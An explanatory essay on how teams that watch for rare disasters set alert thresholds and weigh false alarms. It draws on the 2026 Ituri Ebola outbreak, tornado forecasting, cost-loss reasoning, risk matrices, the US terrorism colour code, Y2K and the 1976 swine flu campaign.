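# False alarms and alert thresholds in teams that watch for catastrophes

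## What a monitoring team does and how a warning can be wrong

A monitoring team watches for signs of a rare disaster so that it can warn others in time for them to act. Examples include seismologists at tsunami warning centres, epidemiologists who look for outbreaks, intelligence analysts who look for preparations for an attack, and a few small groups that try to cover threats to the whole world, including AI. The early signs are usually weak and usually have an ordinary explanation, so the team has to set an alert threshold, the level of evidence or probability at which it issues a warning or passes a case upward. A low threshold will often lead to false alarms, which may cause people to stop listening, while a high one may delay the warning until it is too late to help. The standard rule for choosing a threshold weighs the harm from a needless alarm against the harm from a missed disaster.

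A warning also needs people who are ready for it. The UN's disaster-reduction office, UNDRR, lists four elements in its glossary entry *early warning system*: knowledge of the risks, detection and forecasting, warnings from an official source, and preparedness among those who receive them. A monitoring team does the detection and forecasting and some of the warning, and depends on other people for the rest.

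### One signal in Ituri

On 5 May 2026 the World Health Organization (WHO) received a report of an unknown illness with many deaths in Mongbwalu, a mining area in Ituri province in the north-eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. Four health workers had died there within four days, according to WHO (2026). Outbreak monitors call such a report a signal, meaning an unchecked indication of a possible threat. A signal has to pass through detection, verification and assessment before it leads to an alert and then to action, and different people decide at each step.

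A warning can start with a report from almost anyone. *Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023) describes how analysts at WHO's headquarters scan news sites, social media and official websites with software that helps sort the text. They can discard an item, watch it for a week or two, or treat it as a signal and ask for verification. Much of the sorting happens at more local levels. WHO's field guide, *Early Warning Alert and Response in Emergencies* (2022), gives the example of a health worker who reports three deaths in one village because the instructions are to report any cluster of more than two unexplained deaths in a week. The supervisor learns that the three people died in a car accident, records this and takes no further action.

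Detection was slow in Ituri. The first known patient, a health worker, fell ill on 24 April and died in the provincial capital, Bunia. A close contact died on 28 April, and on 30 April field tests in Bunia came back negative for Ebola virus, according to Magome's (2026) Associated Press timeline, *The Ebola outbreak started weeks ago, officials say*. The results were correct, but the tests were for Ebola virus, which caused most of Congo's earlier outbreaks. The Ituri outbreak came from the rarer, related Bundibugyo virus, which also causes Ebola disease.

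Verification means finding out whether the reported event happened. WHO asks for this to be done within 24 hours if possible, preferably by local staff, who phone or visit the person who made the report. They check whether the source knows about health, whether independent sources have reported the same thing, and whether the symptoms make sense together. When headquarters picks up a signal, WHO's country office asks the health ministry about it, and WHO can send a formal request to the government's designated contact office.

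In Ituri this step took ten days. A rapid response team investigated the affected districts on 13 May. The provincial laboratory ran the standard Ebola test on 20 samples, and all were negative. On 15 May the national laboratory in Kinshasa found a virus of the Ebola family in eight samples, and sequencing identified it as Bundibugyo.

Next, someone has to judge how bad the event could get. WHO gives this job to trained district staff, ideally within 48 hours of verification. They consider the disease, the number of people exposed and the local circumstances, and agree on a rating that combines how likely serious consequences are with how serious they would be. They have to use the top ratings sparingly because many such systems take in 100 signals or more a week, and a team that rated half of them as severe would overwhelm the people who respond. An alarm can also do harm itself. After officials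 declared a plague outbreak in the Indian city of Surat in 1994, with 197 cases and 54 deaths, half a million people fled within a week.

After an alert, the decision passes from analysts to officials. Congo's health ministry declared the outbreak on 15 May, the day of the laboratory result. WHO's Director-General consulted Congo and Uganda, where doctors had found infected travellers. On 17 May (16 May in WHO's first notice), he determined that the outbreak was a public health emergency of international concern, a formal status under the International Health Regulations. Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, declared a continental emergency on 18 May. According to WHO's *Ebola outbreak in Africa* (2026), the expert committee that advises the Director-General first met on 19 May, after he had made his decision.

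Other people must act on a warning, including ministries, clinics, border staff and families burying their dead. By the day of the declaration, health workers had counted 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths. WHO described a "critical four-week detection gap" between the first symptoms and laboratory confirmation, although its own dates are about three weeks apart. It suggested that health workers did not much suspect Ebola while other fevers were circulating. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 12,550 confirmed cases by 2 December, including 6,209 deaths. Nobody can say how many of these cases and deaths an earlier alert would have prevented, since insecurity and incomplete contact tracing also hampered the response.

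Even a prompt alert can fail if no one acts on it in time. Jaime, Tozier de la Poterie and colleagues (2026) trace the history of early warning in humanitarian work in *The Long Road to Acting Ahead*. They find that gaps in communication, local capacity, financing and political will kept warnings from reliably leading to timely action.

### Four outcomes

The signal from Mongbwalu was real, but most signals are not. In an earlier Ebola epidemic in Congo, WHO counted 195,601 signals over two years, about 280 a day, and staff had to investigate each one. They judged 30,728 to be suspected cases, and 804 of those turned out to be confirmed or probable Ebola, roughly one in 240 of all signals. The other 194,797 were false alarms for the investigators who checked them, but not for the public, who never heard about them. Each link in the chain has its own threshold, so anyone who counts errors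 has to say which link they mean.

Any one threshold has four possible outcomes. The table shows them with numbers from a famous early trial, the American meteorologist John Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884.

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Hit: 28 | False alarm: 72 |
| **No alert** | Miss: 23 | Correct silence: 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, recounts a critic's point that he could have scored 98.2% by never forecasting a tornado. When an event is rare, a team that never warns anyone is nearly always correct, so overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure of a monitoring team. The table also leaves out timing, so the Ituri declaration counts as a hit even though 80 people had already died.

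The false-alarm ratio is the share of alerts that were not followed by the event. Finley issued 100 alerts and 72 were false alarms, so his ratio was 72%. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without the event in which an alert went out anyway. Finley issued alerts in 72 of the 2,752 cases with no tornado, so his rate was 2.6%.

Even specialists mix up "false alarm rate" and "false alarm ratio". *False alarms and close calls*, an article on American tornado warnings, gives the National Weather Service's "false alarm rate" for 2003 as 0.76, because a tornado followed only about one warning in four. In the terms used here, that is a ratio. A rate of 0.76 would have meant that the Service issued warnings on about three-quarters of the occasions when no tornado came. The article's 2009 *Corrigendum* is titled "False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?" The abbreviation FAR can stand for either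 term, so readers still have to check the formula.

### Why most alerts about rare disasters are false

As disasters get rarer, a larger share of alerts is false, even if the false-alarm rate stays the same. Suppose a sign appears in 90% of the weeks that precede a disaster and in 1% of all other weeks, disasters strike one week in 1,000, and the team issues an alert whenever it sees the sign. Out of 100,000 weeks, 100 precede a disaster, and the sign appears in 90 of them. It also appears in 999 of the other 99,900 weeks. The team therefore issues 1,089 alerts, and about 92% of them are false, although its false-alarm rate is only 1%.

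The sign is a good one. What spoils the result is the base rate, that is, how often the event happens before anyone considers any particular sign. There are so many quiet weeks that 1% of them far outnumbers 90% of the dangerous ones. If we keep the sign exactly as it is and change only the frequency of disasters, the 100,000 weeks come out like this:

| Disasters strike | Hits | False alarms | False-alarm ratio |
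|---|---|---|---|
| One week in 100 | 900 | 990 | 52% |
| One week in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 92% |
| One week in 10,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 99% |

Even with a better sign, false alarms could still outnumber hits. If the sign appeared before every disaster, the ratio in the middle row would fall only from 92% to 91%. If it appeared in 0.1% of quiet weeks instead of 1%, there would still be slightly more false alarms than hits.

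The false-alarm rate can also make a team look better than it is because the rate depends on the unit of time. If we count days instead of weeks, the same 999 false alarms fall among roughly 700,000 quiet days, and the rate drops to about 0.14%, while the false-alarm ratio stays the same. When a team quotes a low false-alarm rate for a rare event, it is worth asking how many of its alerts came true.

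The alerts are still useful. The sign is 90 times as common before disasters as at other times, so seeing it multiplies the odds of a disaster by 90 and raises the chance from 0.1% to a little over 8%, or one in twelve. Most people would want to hear about a one-in-twelve chance of catastrophe. Such alerts would be fairly frequent, though. A disaster happens about once every thousand weeks, or 19 years, so someone who spent a 40-year career on this team could expect to see about two disasters and some twenty false alarms.

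The same arithmetic explains why teams verify alerts. Suppose the team waits for a second sign that is as good as the first and independent of it. Then 81 of the 90 hits remain, but only about ten of the 999 false alarms do, so nearly nine in ten alerts are now true. However, the team misses nine more disasters, on top of the ten that the first sign missed, and loses whatever time the second check takes. Independence matters because two newspapers that repeat one rumour amount to a single source. The second check can also mislead, as the negative Ebola tests in Bunia did.

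### Who tires of alarms

Alarms reach the public, the officials who must act on them, and the team's own staff, and any of these groups can tire of alarms.

In Carnation, Washington, a town downstream of a dam, the warning siren has sounded falsely many times. One resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether the danger was real: "I just don't trust it anymore." This is the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to warnings because earlier ones were false. The name comes from Aesop's fable of a shepherd boy who repeatedly tricks villagers by crying "wolf", so nobody believes him when a real wolf comes.

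The boy in the fable lies. He cries wolf whether or not he has seen anything, so his cries carry no information about wolves. A monitoring team is honest but uncertain. In the worked example, eleven alerts in twelve are false, but the odds of disaster are still 90 times higher after an alert than before it, so a town that ignored the team as it would the boy would lose a good warning. How often people do this is an open question, and *False alarms and close calls* challenges the conventional wisdom that false alarms make the public less willing to respond.

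Officials are a smaller audience, but often the decisive one, and they may fail to act for reasons other than weariness of false alarms. *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes Els Torreele, who wrote an independent panel's report on mpox, about the outbreak in central Africa. By 2023 cases were rising and a new variant was spreading through sexual contact, yet "nobody was really listening until August 2024", when WHO and Africa CDC declared an emergency. The warnings were correct, and Torreele attributes the inaction to decades of neglect of the poor communities where the virus circulated. A monitoring team that blamed its own false alarms for such inaction would raise its threshold for no good reason.

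The staff hear more alarms than anyone, and they can develop alert fatigue, which means they miss or dismiss alerts because there are too many. Hospitals are the best-known case. EBSCO's reference article *Alarm Fatigue* gives an average of 1,000 alarms per shift. WHO warns that if outbreak teams lack the capacity to sort their signals, staff may become overwhelmed and demotivated and could then miss events.

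Writers often treat the cry-wolf effect and alert fatigue as the same thing. The subtitle of *Alert fatigue by other names* (2013), a review written for a degree in medical informatics, describes it as a review of "the 'cry wolf' effect". It seems better to separate them, because they have different causes. The cry-wolf effect is a loss of trust, driven by the false-alarm ratio as recipients see it, meaning the share of warnings that come to nothing. Alert fatigue is a shortage of attention, which volume alone can produce. A nurse who faced 1,000 alarms in a shift would miss some even if every one were true. The team in the worked example issues one alert about every 21 months, nearly all of them false, so it could lose a town's trust without tiring its analysts. The Ebola investigators had 280 signals a day that the public never heard about, so they could be overwhelmed without losing public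 trust. Hiring more analysts would help the investigators but would not address the town's loss of trust.

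## How an alert threshold is chosen

The standard rule needs two quantities. C is the cost of acting on an alert, and L is the loss that the action avoids. Let p be the probability of the disaster, given everything the team knows. If people act, they pay C whether or not the disaster comes. If they do nothing, they lose L with probability p, which averages out at p × L. Acting is cheaper on average whenever C is smaller than p × L, or in other words when

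p > C/L

Under the cost-loss rule, the alert threshold is the probability C/L, where C is the cost of acting and L is the loss that acting would prevent if the event occurred. For example, an evacuation that costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of harm is worth ordering once the probability passes 5%.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's fable. Sending six villagers up the hill for an hour costs $60, at $10 each. Losing three sheep to a wolf costs $600, at $200 each. C/L is therefore 10%, and the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Even if 90% of his cries were false alarms, the villagers would be no worse off for answering them all. A set of alerts pays for itself as long as the share that come true is larger than C/L, so a high false-alarm ratio does not by itself show that a threshold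 is too low.

### Choosing a point on a curve

Teams often have a reading, such as the number of unexplained deaths in a district, instead of a probability, and they need a cut-off. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, deals with this problem. Readings vary in quiet weeks and in the weeks before a disaster, and the two ranges overlap. The cut-off, or criterion, has to fall somewhere in the overlap. If the team lowers it, both hits and false alarms increase.

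Each possible alert threshold has a hit rate (the share of disasters that an alert preceded) and a false-alarm rate. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives a curve that runs from no alerts to an alert every week. A better warning sign gives a higher curve, with more hits for the same false-alarm rate. People often confuse the quality of the evidence, which determines the curve, with the team's caution, which determines the point on it.

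Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, works out the cheapest point. Let s be the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. If the team loosens its criterion slightly, each extra hit saves L − C and each extra false alarm costs C. Loosening is worthwhile until the two balance, which happens where the slope of the curve is

dH/dF = [C/(L − C)] × [(1 − s)/s]

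The slope at any point is how many times more common the borderline reading is before a disaster than in a quiet week. Multiplying the slope by the base-rate odds, s/(1 − s), gives the odds of disaster for that reading. At the best point these odds are C/(L − C), or a probability of C/L, so the curve and the cost-loss rule give the same threshold.

Suppose L is 50 times C, which makes the threshold 2%, and disasters strike one week in 1,000. The required slope is then 999/49, or about 20. The sign in the earlier worked example was 90 times as common before disasters as at other times, so it easily justifies an alert. If disasters struck only one week in 10,000, the threshold would still be 2%, but the required slope would be about 204 and the same sign would no longer be enough.

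### The argument for very low thresholds

For catastrophes, the cost-loss rule seems to lead to an extreme conclusion. The argument runs as follows.

1. A team should choose the threshold that costs least on average.
2. The threshold that costs least on average is C/L.
3. In a catastrophe, L is enormously larger than C.
4. People who receive the alert will act on it, and their action will avert the loss.
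5. An alert costs nothing beyond C. It takes no attention away from other alerts and does not weaken the response to later ones.
6. The team should therefore set a very low threshold and accept that nearly all its alerts will be false.

If an alert costs $10 million and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the threshold is a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe. Anyone who rejects that threshold has to reject one of the premises behind it.

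People who object to judging a policy by its average cost may have reason to set the threshold even lower. False alarms are small, regular expenses and a miss is a rare, ruinous one, so someone who mainly wants to avoid ruin will accept more false alarms. Stephenson simulated a hazard that occurs one day in 30, with a C/L of 10%. A false-alarm rate of 8% gave the lowest average loss, and a rate of 23% did most to limit the largest losses. On his curve, the hit rate rises from about 48% to 75% between these two points.

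The same paper also shows that, as events become vanishingly rare, a warning system can beat doing nothing, on average, only if it warns much less often than the events occur. This result assumes that forecasts catch a shrinking share of events as the events become more extreme, and that L has a ceiling, so C/L cannot shrink towards zero. With a hit rate of 1% and a C/L of 10%, a system that issued more than one warning for every ten events would do worse than having no system. If C/L were one in 100,000 instead, the system could issue 1,000 warnings per event and still break even. Whether low thresholds make sense for the rarest disasters therefore depends heavily on the size of L.

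The loss from an unprecedented catastrophe may be unknowable. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, call the choice of losses the hardest and most important part of designing a warning system. They say an agency is "on shaky ground" if it cannot put numbers on its losses and let outsiders examine them. Forecasters can compare their figures for heavy rain with past damage, but an unprecedented catastrophe has left no such record. If two reasonable estimates of L differ by a factor of 100, so do the alert thresholds based on them.

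Uncertainty about L does not in itself justify a higher threshold, because the rule uses the average of the plausible values, and the largest ones dominate that average. In practice, though, a threshold of one in 100,000 is of little use to a team that cannot tell that probability from one in a million, since almost any odd report might pass. C is also easy to underestimate, as the flight of half a million people from Surat showed.

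**The action may not avert the loss.** If it works only some of the time, the expected loss avoided is smaller and the threshold rises in proportion. In the trillion-dollar example, an action with one chance in 100 of preventing the catastrophe would raise the threshold from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. One in 1,000 is still low, but a team that counted the full $1 trillion as avoided would issue many alerts that were not worth their cost.

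Roulston and Smith show that the best threshold is still C/L when some people ignore warnings, as long as a fixed share of people comply and only those who comply bear the cost. Non-compliance then reduces the costs and the benefits in the same proportion. The threshold has to rise when the alert costs the same however few people heed it, as a televised emergency broadcast might.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one security centre, where analysts watch a computer network for intruders, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. If each alert took ten minutes to check, staff would spend about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year, for every genuine alert. Checking a false alarm also means missing whatever the analyst would have found in that time. Once there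 are more alerts than staff can check, the best they can do is rank them and work down from the top. The threshold is then, in effect, the point where they run out of time, and lowering the official threshold only adds alerts that nobody reads.

### A loose rule and a strict one

An alert may also change how people respond to later ones. The earlier example of 100,000 weeks with 100 disasters shows how much this matters. A loose rule gives 90 hits and 999 false alarms, and a strict one gives 60 hits and 100 false alarms. Each alert costs 1, whether or not anyone heeds it, and each heeded hit saves 50.

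| | Strict, 90% heeded | Loose, 90% heeded | Loose, 60% heeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 160 | 1,089 | 1,089 |
| Heeded hits | 54 | 81 | 54 |
| Savings | 2,700 | 4,050 | 2,700 |
| Cost of alerts | 160 | 1,089 | 1,089 |
| **Net benefit** | **2,540** | **2,961** | **1,611** |

If people heed 90% of alerts under either rule, the loose rule is better by 421, even though eleven in twelve of its alerts are false. Compared with the strict rule, it adds 30 hits and 899 false alarms, so about 3.2% of the extra alerts are true. At that rate of heeding, an alert needs only about a 2.2% chance of being true to be worth issuing.

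If false alarms lead people to heed only 60% of the loose rule's alerts, that rule does much worse than the strict one. The two rules do equally well when people heed about 81% of the loose rule's alerts and still heed 90% of the strict rule's.

A larger L helps the loose rule only up to a point, even though the argument for low thresholds rests on L being large. If each heeded hit saved 500 instead of 50, the break-even point would fall from 81% to 62%, but no saving, however large, would bring it below 60%. This is because at 60% heeding, both rules lead people to act before 54 disasters, and the loose rule costs 929 more. A loss of trust can therefore defeat the argument for low thresholds however terrible the catastrophe is. The other objections mostly raise the threshold by some factor, which a large enough L can outweigh.

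Roulston and Smith looked for the best threshold when compliance depends on the threshold itself. In their simplest model, the share of people who comply equals the warning threshold, so a forecaster who warns at 30% gets 30% compliance. The best threshold is then about 58%, even when the cost of acting (C) is tiny compared with the loss it prevents (L). They note that this is close to the 60% that Britain's weather service, the Met Office, was using for its early warnings. However, in the model every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally common, so the event happens half the time. Catastrophes are much rarer, so the figure is a poor guide to them.

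In a second model, both the rarity of confident forecasts and the public's tolerance of false alarms can vary. With a C/L of 1%, frequent confident forecasts and a mildly intolerant public, raising the threshold from 1% to about 30% cuts the average cost by more than half. With rare confident forecasts and a very intolerant public, the gain is under 5%, because such a public responds only to near-certain warnings, which are rare. A team that watches for rare disasters is probably closer to this second case, and if its public is that intolerant, changing the threshold will help little.

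Roulston and Smith chose these compliance curves for illustration and describe the real relationship as poorly understood. The example has the same weakness, because it assumes the fall from 90% to 60%. The loose rule produces about one false alarm every two years, and we would need measurements to know whether that would make people heed alerts so much less.

### Graded alerts

With a single threshold, a team can only stay silent or raise a full alarm. A graded alert has several levels, with cheaper responses at the lower ones, and the cost-loss rule applies to each step. Suppose a cheap action, such as putting hospitals on notice, costs 1 and avoids a loss of 50, while a full response costs 20 and avoids a loss of 200. The cheap action is worth taking when the chance of disaster is above 2%. Moving up to the full response costs a further 19 and avoids a further 150, so it is worth doing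 above about 13%. The earlier sign, which raised the chance of disaster to a little over 8%, would justify the notice to hospitals but not the full response.

Grading alerts by level makes false alarms less of a worry, because a false alarm at the lowest level does little harm and may never reach the public. It also lets a team act on weak evidence while it looks for stronger evidence. These advantages depend on the team having something useful to do at the lower levels that takes few resources.

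Weather services grade their warnings by both severity and likelihood. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) gives an example for 24-hour rainfall in Sydney. The matrix has three severity categories that call for warnings, more than 100, 150 and 200 mm, and probability cut-offs of 10%, 40% and 70%. Taggart and Wilke require that the bottom row and the left-hand column never produce a warning, and that the warning level never falls as likelihood or severity rises. The colours below are one illustration that meets both conditions.

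| Probability | 100 mm or less | Over 100 mm | Over 150 mm | Over 200 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | None | Orange | Red | Red |
| 40% to 70% | None | Yellow | Orange | Red |
| 10% to 40% | None | Yellow | Yellow | Orange |
| Under 10% | None | None | None | None |

The forecaster marks one cell in each column and issues the highest level among them. Suppose the chances of exceeding 100, 150 and 200 mm are 66%, 45% and 8%. The marked cells are yellow, orange and no warning, so the forecaster issues an orange warning. The minimum chance for an orange warning is 70% for more than 100 mm but only 10% for more than 200 mm. This is a form of the cost-loss rule, since a larger loss justifies action at a lower probability.

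Small flaws in such a matrix can produce perverse warnings. The Met Office's published version gives a yellow warning to some severe outcomes even in the lowest likelihood band, which has no lower limit. If forecasters followed it literally, they would have to keep a yellow warning in force every day, although in practice they do not. Taggart and Wilke also show that severity categories cause problems if they do not overlap. A forecast with a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain would lead to no warning, while one with an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse would lead to a yellow warning. The first forecast is more dangerous, because it carries a 27% chance of at least moderate rain. Defining the categories as "over 100 mm", "over 150 mm" and so on removes the problem.

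A tidy matrix may still have the wrong thresholds if nobody worked out the losses that would follow from each warning level. Economou and colleagues found that no set of losses would justify the rule in the Met Office's automatic first-guess tool, which advises the forecasters who issue the warnings. They built an alternative that picks the warning level with the lowest expected loss, and compared the two on rainfall in Devon during one winter. The Met Office tool issued fewer high-level warnings than the alternative designed for a typical user, so it may have issued too few for people who particularly want to avoid harm.

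### The American colour code

The Met Office pairs its yellow, amber and red warnings with the advice "be aware", "be prepared" and "take action". The United States had a graded terrorism alert system from 2002 to 2011, but most people had nothing different to do at each level. The White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive-3* (2002) set up five levels of risk: green for "low", blue for "general", yellow for "significant", orange for "high" and red for "severe". It gave no probabilities and explicitly relied on qualitative judgement.

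The directive suggested measures for federal agencies. At orange, for example, they were to consider extra precautions at public events, and at red they might close public buildings. But the system was voluntary for states and businesses, and ordinary citizens got no list of steps for each colour. During an orange alert over the 2003 year-end holidays, officials advised people to travel as usual. In *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, the security writer Schneier contrasts the colours with DEFCON, the American military's five-level scale, in which each change requires units to carry out specific procedures.

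The cost-loss rule cannot supply a threshold for an alert level that has no action attached, because there is no cost of acting to compare with the loss avoided. Officials then have little basis for deciding where one level ends and the next begins. In September 2003 the Department of Homeland Security decided that it would raise its threat level only on credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack. It raised the level for the transport sector after the London bombings of July 2005, although its secretary said there was no specific, credible information about an attack in the United States.

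*Color Bind* (2007), by the political scientists Shapiro and Cohen, argues that the US terrorism alert system depended on persuasion. The federal government could not order states, cities and companies to act, so an alert worked only if they believed that protection would cost them less than the attack they expected to avoid. A nationwide alert does little to persuade any one of them. If an alert raised the chance of an attack somewhere to 10%, and 1,000 sites were equally likely targets, each site would face a risk of one in 10,000. Police in Phoenix went onto twelve-hour shifts for the first orange alert, in September 2002, but not for later ones.

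Surveys from 2003 suggest that the public understood the colours but rarely acted on them. Shapiro and Cohen report that 73% of respondents could name the current level, but only 9% had changed their daily routine because of the alerts. *Homeland Security* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, drew on questionnaires from 26 federal agencies and 43 states and territories, which said they generally lacked the specific threat information and guidance they needed to choose protective measures. Most of the federal agencies already operated at a high level of security, so they changed little when the colour went to orange.

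The system also had other problems, which make it hard to say how much the missing actions contributed to its failure. In February 2003 the administration lowered the level to yellow so that it could raise it again when the Iraq war began without going to red, and by 2004 about 40% of the public believed that politics played some part in the changes. But one comparison suggests that the missing actions mattered. In the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), the leaders of a review panel said that the system had worked reasonably well for emergency services, which had built up clear expectations with the Department through constant effort, and poorly for the public. The panel agreed unanimously that any system of levels that was kept needed substantial reform, and recommended that every public alert include steps for people to take.

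The panel also noted that the government had no reliable way to lower the level once it had raised it. The country never went below yellow, so people learned nothing new from a yellow level. When the government scrapped the system in April 2011, the level had been orange for aviation and yellow for everyone else for nearly five years (The Washington Times, 2011). *New National Terrorism Advisory System* (White House, 2011) describes a replacement with only two levels, "elevated" and "imminent". Officials would issue an alert only when they had information about a specific or credible threat, and each alert would summarise the threat and set out what to do.

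## When a warning without a disaster is a false alarm

The standard table counts an alert as a false alarm when no disaster follows. This count is useful for setting a threshold but crude for judging a team, because a disaster can fail to follow for four reasons. The reported sign may never have existed. It may have been real but carried only a small chance of disaster. The disaster may have started and stopped early. Or people may have acted on the alert and prevented the harm.

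| Case | What happened | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty signal | Equipment or people reported a sign that was not there | Recheck the sample, log or source. Is the sign still there? |
| Low-probability warning | The sign was real, but the threat never developed | Gather the team's other warnings at the same probability. Did about that share come true? |
| Near miss | The threat developed but stopped short, and not because of the warning | Is there independent evidence of the threat and of what stopped it? |
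| Averted harm | People acted on the warning and stopped the harm | Find similar places that faced the threat and did not act. Did they suffer? |

The siren in Carnation gave a faulty signal. According to Nautilus, a crew working on the warning system set it off by accident, and it blared for more than 40 minutes. The remedy is to repair the system or retrain the crew, and a higher threshold would not have helped. By contrast, the health worker who reported three deaths in one village had seen a real warning sign, even though the deaths turned out to be from a car accident. That report was a low-probability warning, and the rule that produced it may be a good one.

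A near miss can be a reason to worry more, since it shows that the threat exists. In Grimmelmann's (2022) version of the fable, *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, villagers run out, see a wolf at the far end of the clearing, and scold the boy because everyone knows that the local wolves are afraid of people. American tornado statistics also ignore how close a warning came, counting one that misses by two minutes the same as one that misses by two hours. Mackie's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for warning agencies, defines a near miss as an event that came without a warning and could have done harm but did not. Here the term covers any event that almost caused the harm, with or without a warning.

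### A 5% chance of wolf

*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, which KatWoods posted on the forum LessWrong on 15 August 2022, is a well-known illustration of a low-probability warning. A boy warns of a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers find none and call him an alarmist. He gives the same warning on the second day, and only some of them come. On the third day nobody comes, and a wolf eats them all.

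Two independent warnings that each correctly give a 5% chance of a wolf will both pass without one about 90% of the time, yet the villagers gave up on the boy after two quiet days. Even 20 such warnings will all pass without a wolf 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The chance that every warning passes quietly falls below 5% only once there have been 59 of them.

A quiet run does carry some information. If the true chance of a wolf was 1% each time, there was an 82% chance that 20 warnings would all pass without one. That is a little more than twice the chance if the true figure was 5%, so the run should lower the villagers' trust somewhat but not destroy it. These calculations assume that the warnings are independent. Twenty weekly alerts about one suspected wolf are closer to a single warning, so it would be even less surprising if all of them came to nothing.

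In the first version of the parable, the probability of a wolf rose from day to day. The author changed it to 5% throughout after a reader objected that people might conclude they need not worry until the probability reached 15%. Another reader distinguished a boy who states a 5% chance from one who shouts "wolf" whenever he thinks the chance is above 5%, and compared the second boy to an oversensitive car alarm. Both boys might use the same threshold, but only the one who states the probability lets the villagers decide how much to do.

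The parable is simplified in that the boy's 5% estimate is correct. The villagers cannot know that, because a boy who made the number up would have the same record after two days.

### Harm that people prevented

The preparedness paradox is that a warning that prevents harm looks unnecessary afterwards. A common example is the year-2000 computer bug, or Y2K. Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save space, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900, and forecasters predicted widespread failures on 1 January 2000. The United States spent an estimated $100 billion on preparations. When the date came, there was no serious disruption, though reported faults included late Medicare payments, double billing by some credit card companies and the degradation of a spy satellite system.

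The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged in *Y2K Aftermath* (February 2000) that the threat had been real and the spending necessary. It also reported that experts had greatly overestimated how many of the chips embedded in machinery would fail. In late 1998 and early 1999, they projected that 2–3% would fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to 0.001%, at least 2,000 times fewer.

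The Australian economist John Quiggin, a sceptic before 2000, concluded that most of the money spent on Y2K preparations had been wasted. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) compares places that prepared with places that did not. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and months before the deadline its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Italy had no serious trouble, and neither did small businesses and schools that had done little. Quiggin argues that, except for a few critical systems, organisations should have waited and fixed faults as they appeared.

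Defenders of the repairs dispute the comparison. The Senate committee suggested that late starters had caught up quickly by learning from others, that multinational companies had fixed their own foreign sites, and that some operators had switched to manual control. Many had turned their clocks back, which postponed the problem. An article in The Conversation adds that software companies issued their patches worldwide, so people who prepared also protected those who did not. Quiggin replies that the original warning had called for checking huge numbers of individual devices, which nobody could do for Italy from abroad. He also asks why Australia did not rely on other people's repairs if doing so worked so well.

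A US House subcommittee also found that the federal money was well spent. According to Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000), its chairman argued that private companies had spent heavily too and that their boards would not have allowed waste. That argument is weak if Quiggin is right about the incentives. A manager who argued for waiting would gain little by being right and would be blamed for any failure, while one who ordered a full inspection ran almost no risk, since a quiet New Year could always be credited to the inspection.

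Quiggin observed in *Y2K*, 25 years after the event, that hardly anyone had changed their mind and that nobody had carried out a serious evaluation. A software engineer replied in the comments that his team had found faults that would have disrupted pathology services for millions of patients in Queensland. Quiggin recalled that his own organisation had been advised to check even the microwave ovens. Both accounts are probably right. Repairs to some critical systems averted harm, and much of the checking elsewhere was wasted, so a single verdict on the whole warning would mislead.

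The American swine flu campaign of 1976 also ended without a disaster, but the response was not the reason. In February, laboratories identified a new influenza virus in army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. It resembled the virus of the 1918 pandemic and had spread among more than 200 recruits, and most people under 50 had no immunity to it. The government's immunisation advisers met on 10 March. According to *Sencer Decides*, a chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's (1978) study of the episode, most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but none argued for a number at the meeting. David Sencer, who directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), wrote of a "strong possibility" in his memo to the government and asked for a decision within two weeks. On 24 March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the country.

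Some of Sencer's staff had foreseen that people who could not get a vaccine would be angry if a pandemic came, and that the public would accuse the CDC of crying wolf if none came. No pandemic came. The campaign vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks, and then doctors found what looked like too many cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Officials stopped the campaign on 16 December, and the new health secretary dismissed Sencer in February.

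We can't credit the vaccine with averting a pandemic, because the virus had stopped spreading months before the first injections, and no related cases appeared in countries that did not vaccinate. The alert warned of an unlikely event, but acting on it may have been justified by the cost-loss rule. The programme's direct cost was $137 million, so at a 2% chance of a pandemic it was worth paying for if it would have prevented about $7 billion of harm in a pandemic, and at 20% if it would have prevented about $700 million. These figures leave out the injuries from the vaccine and the damage to public trust.

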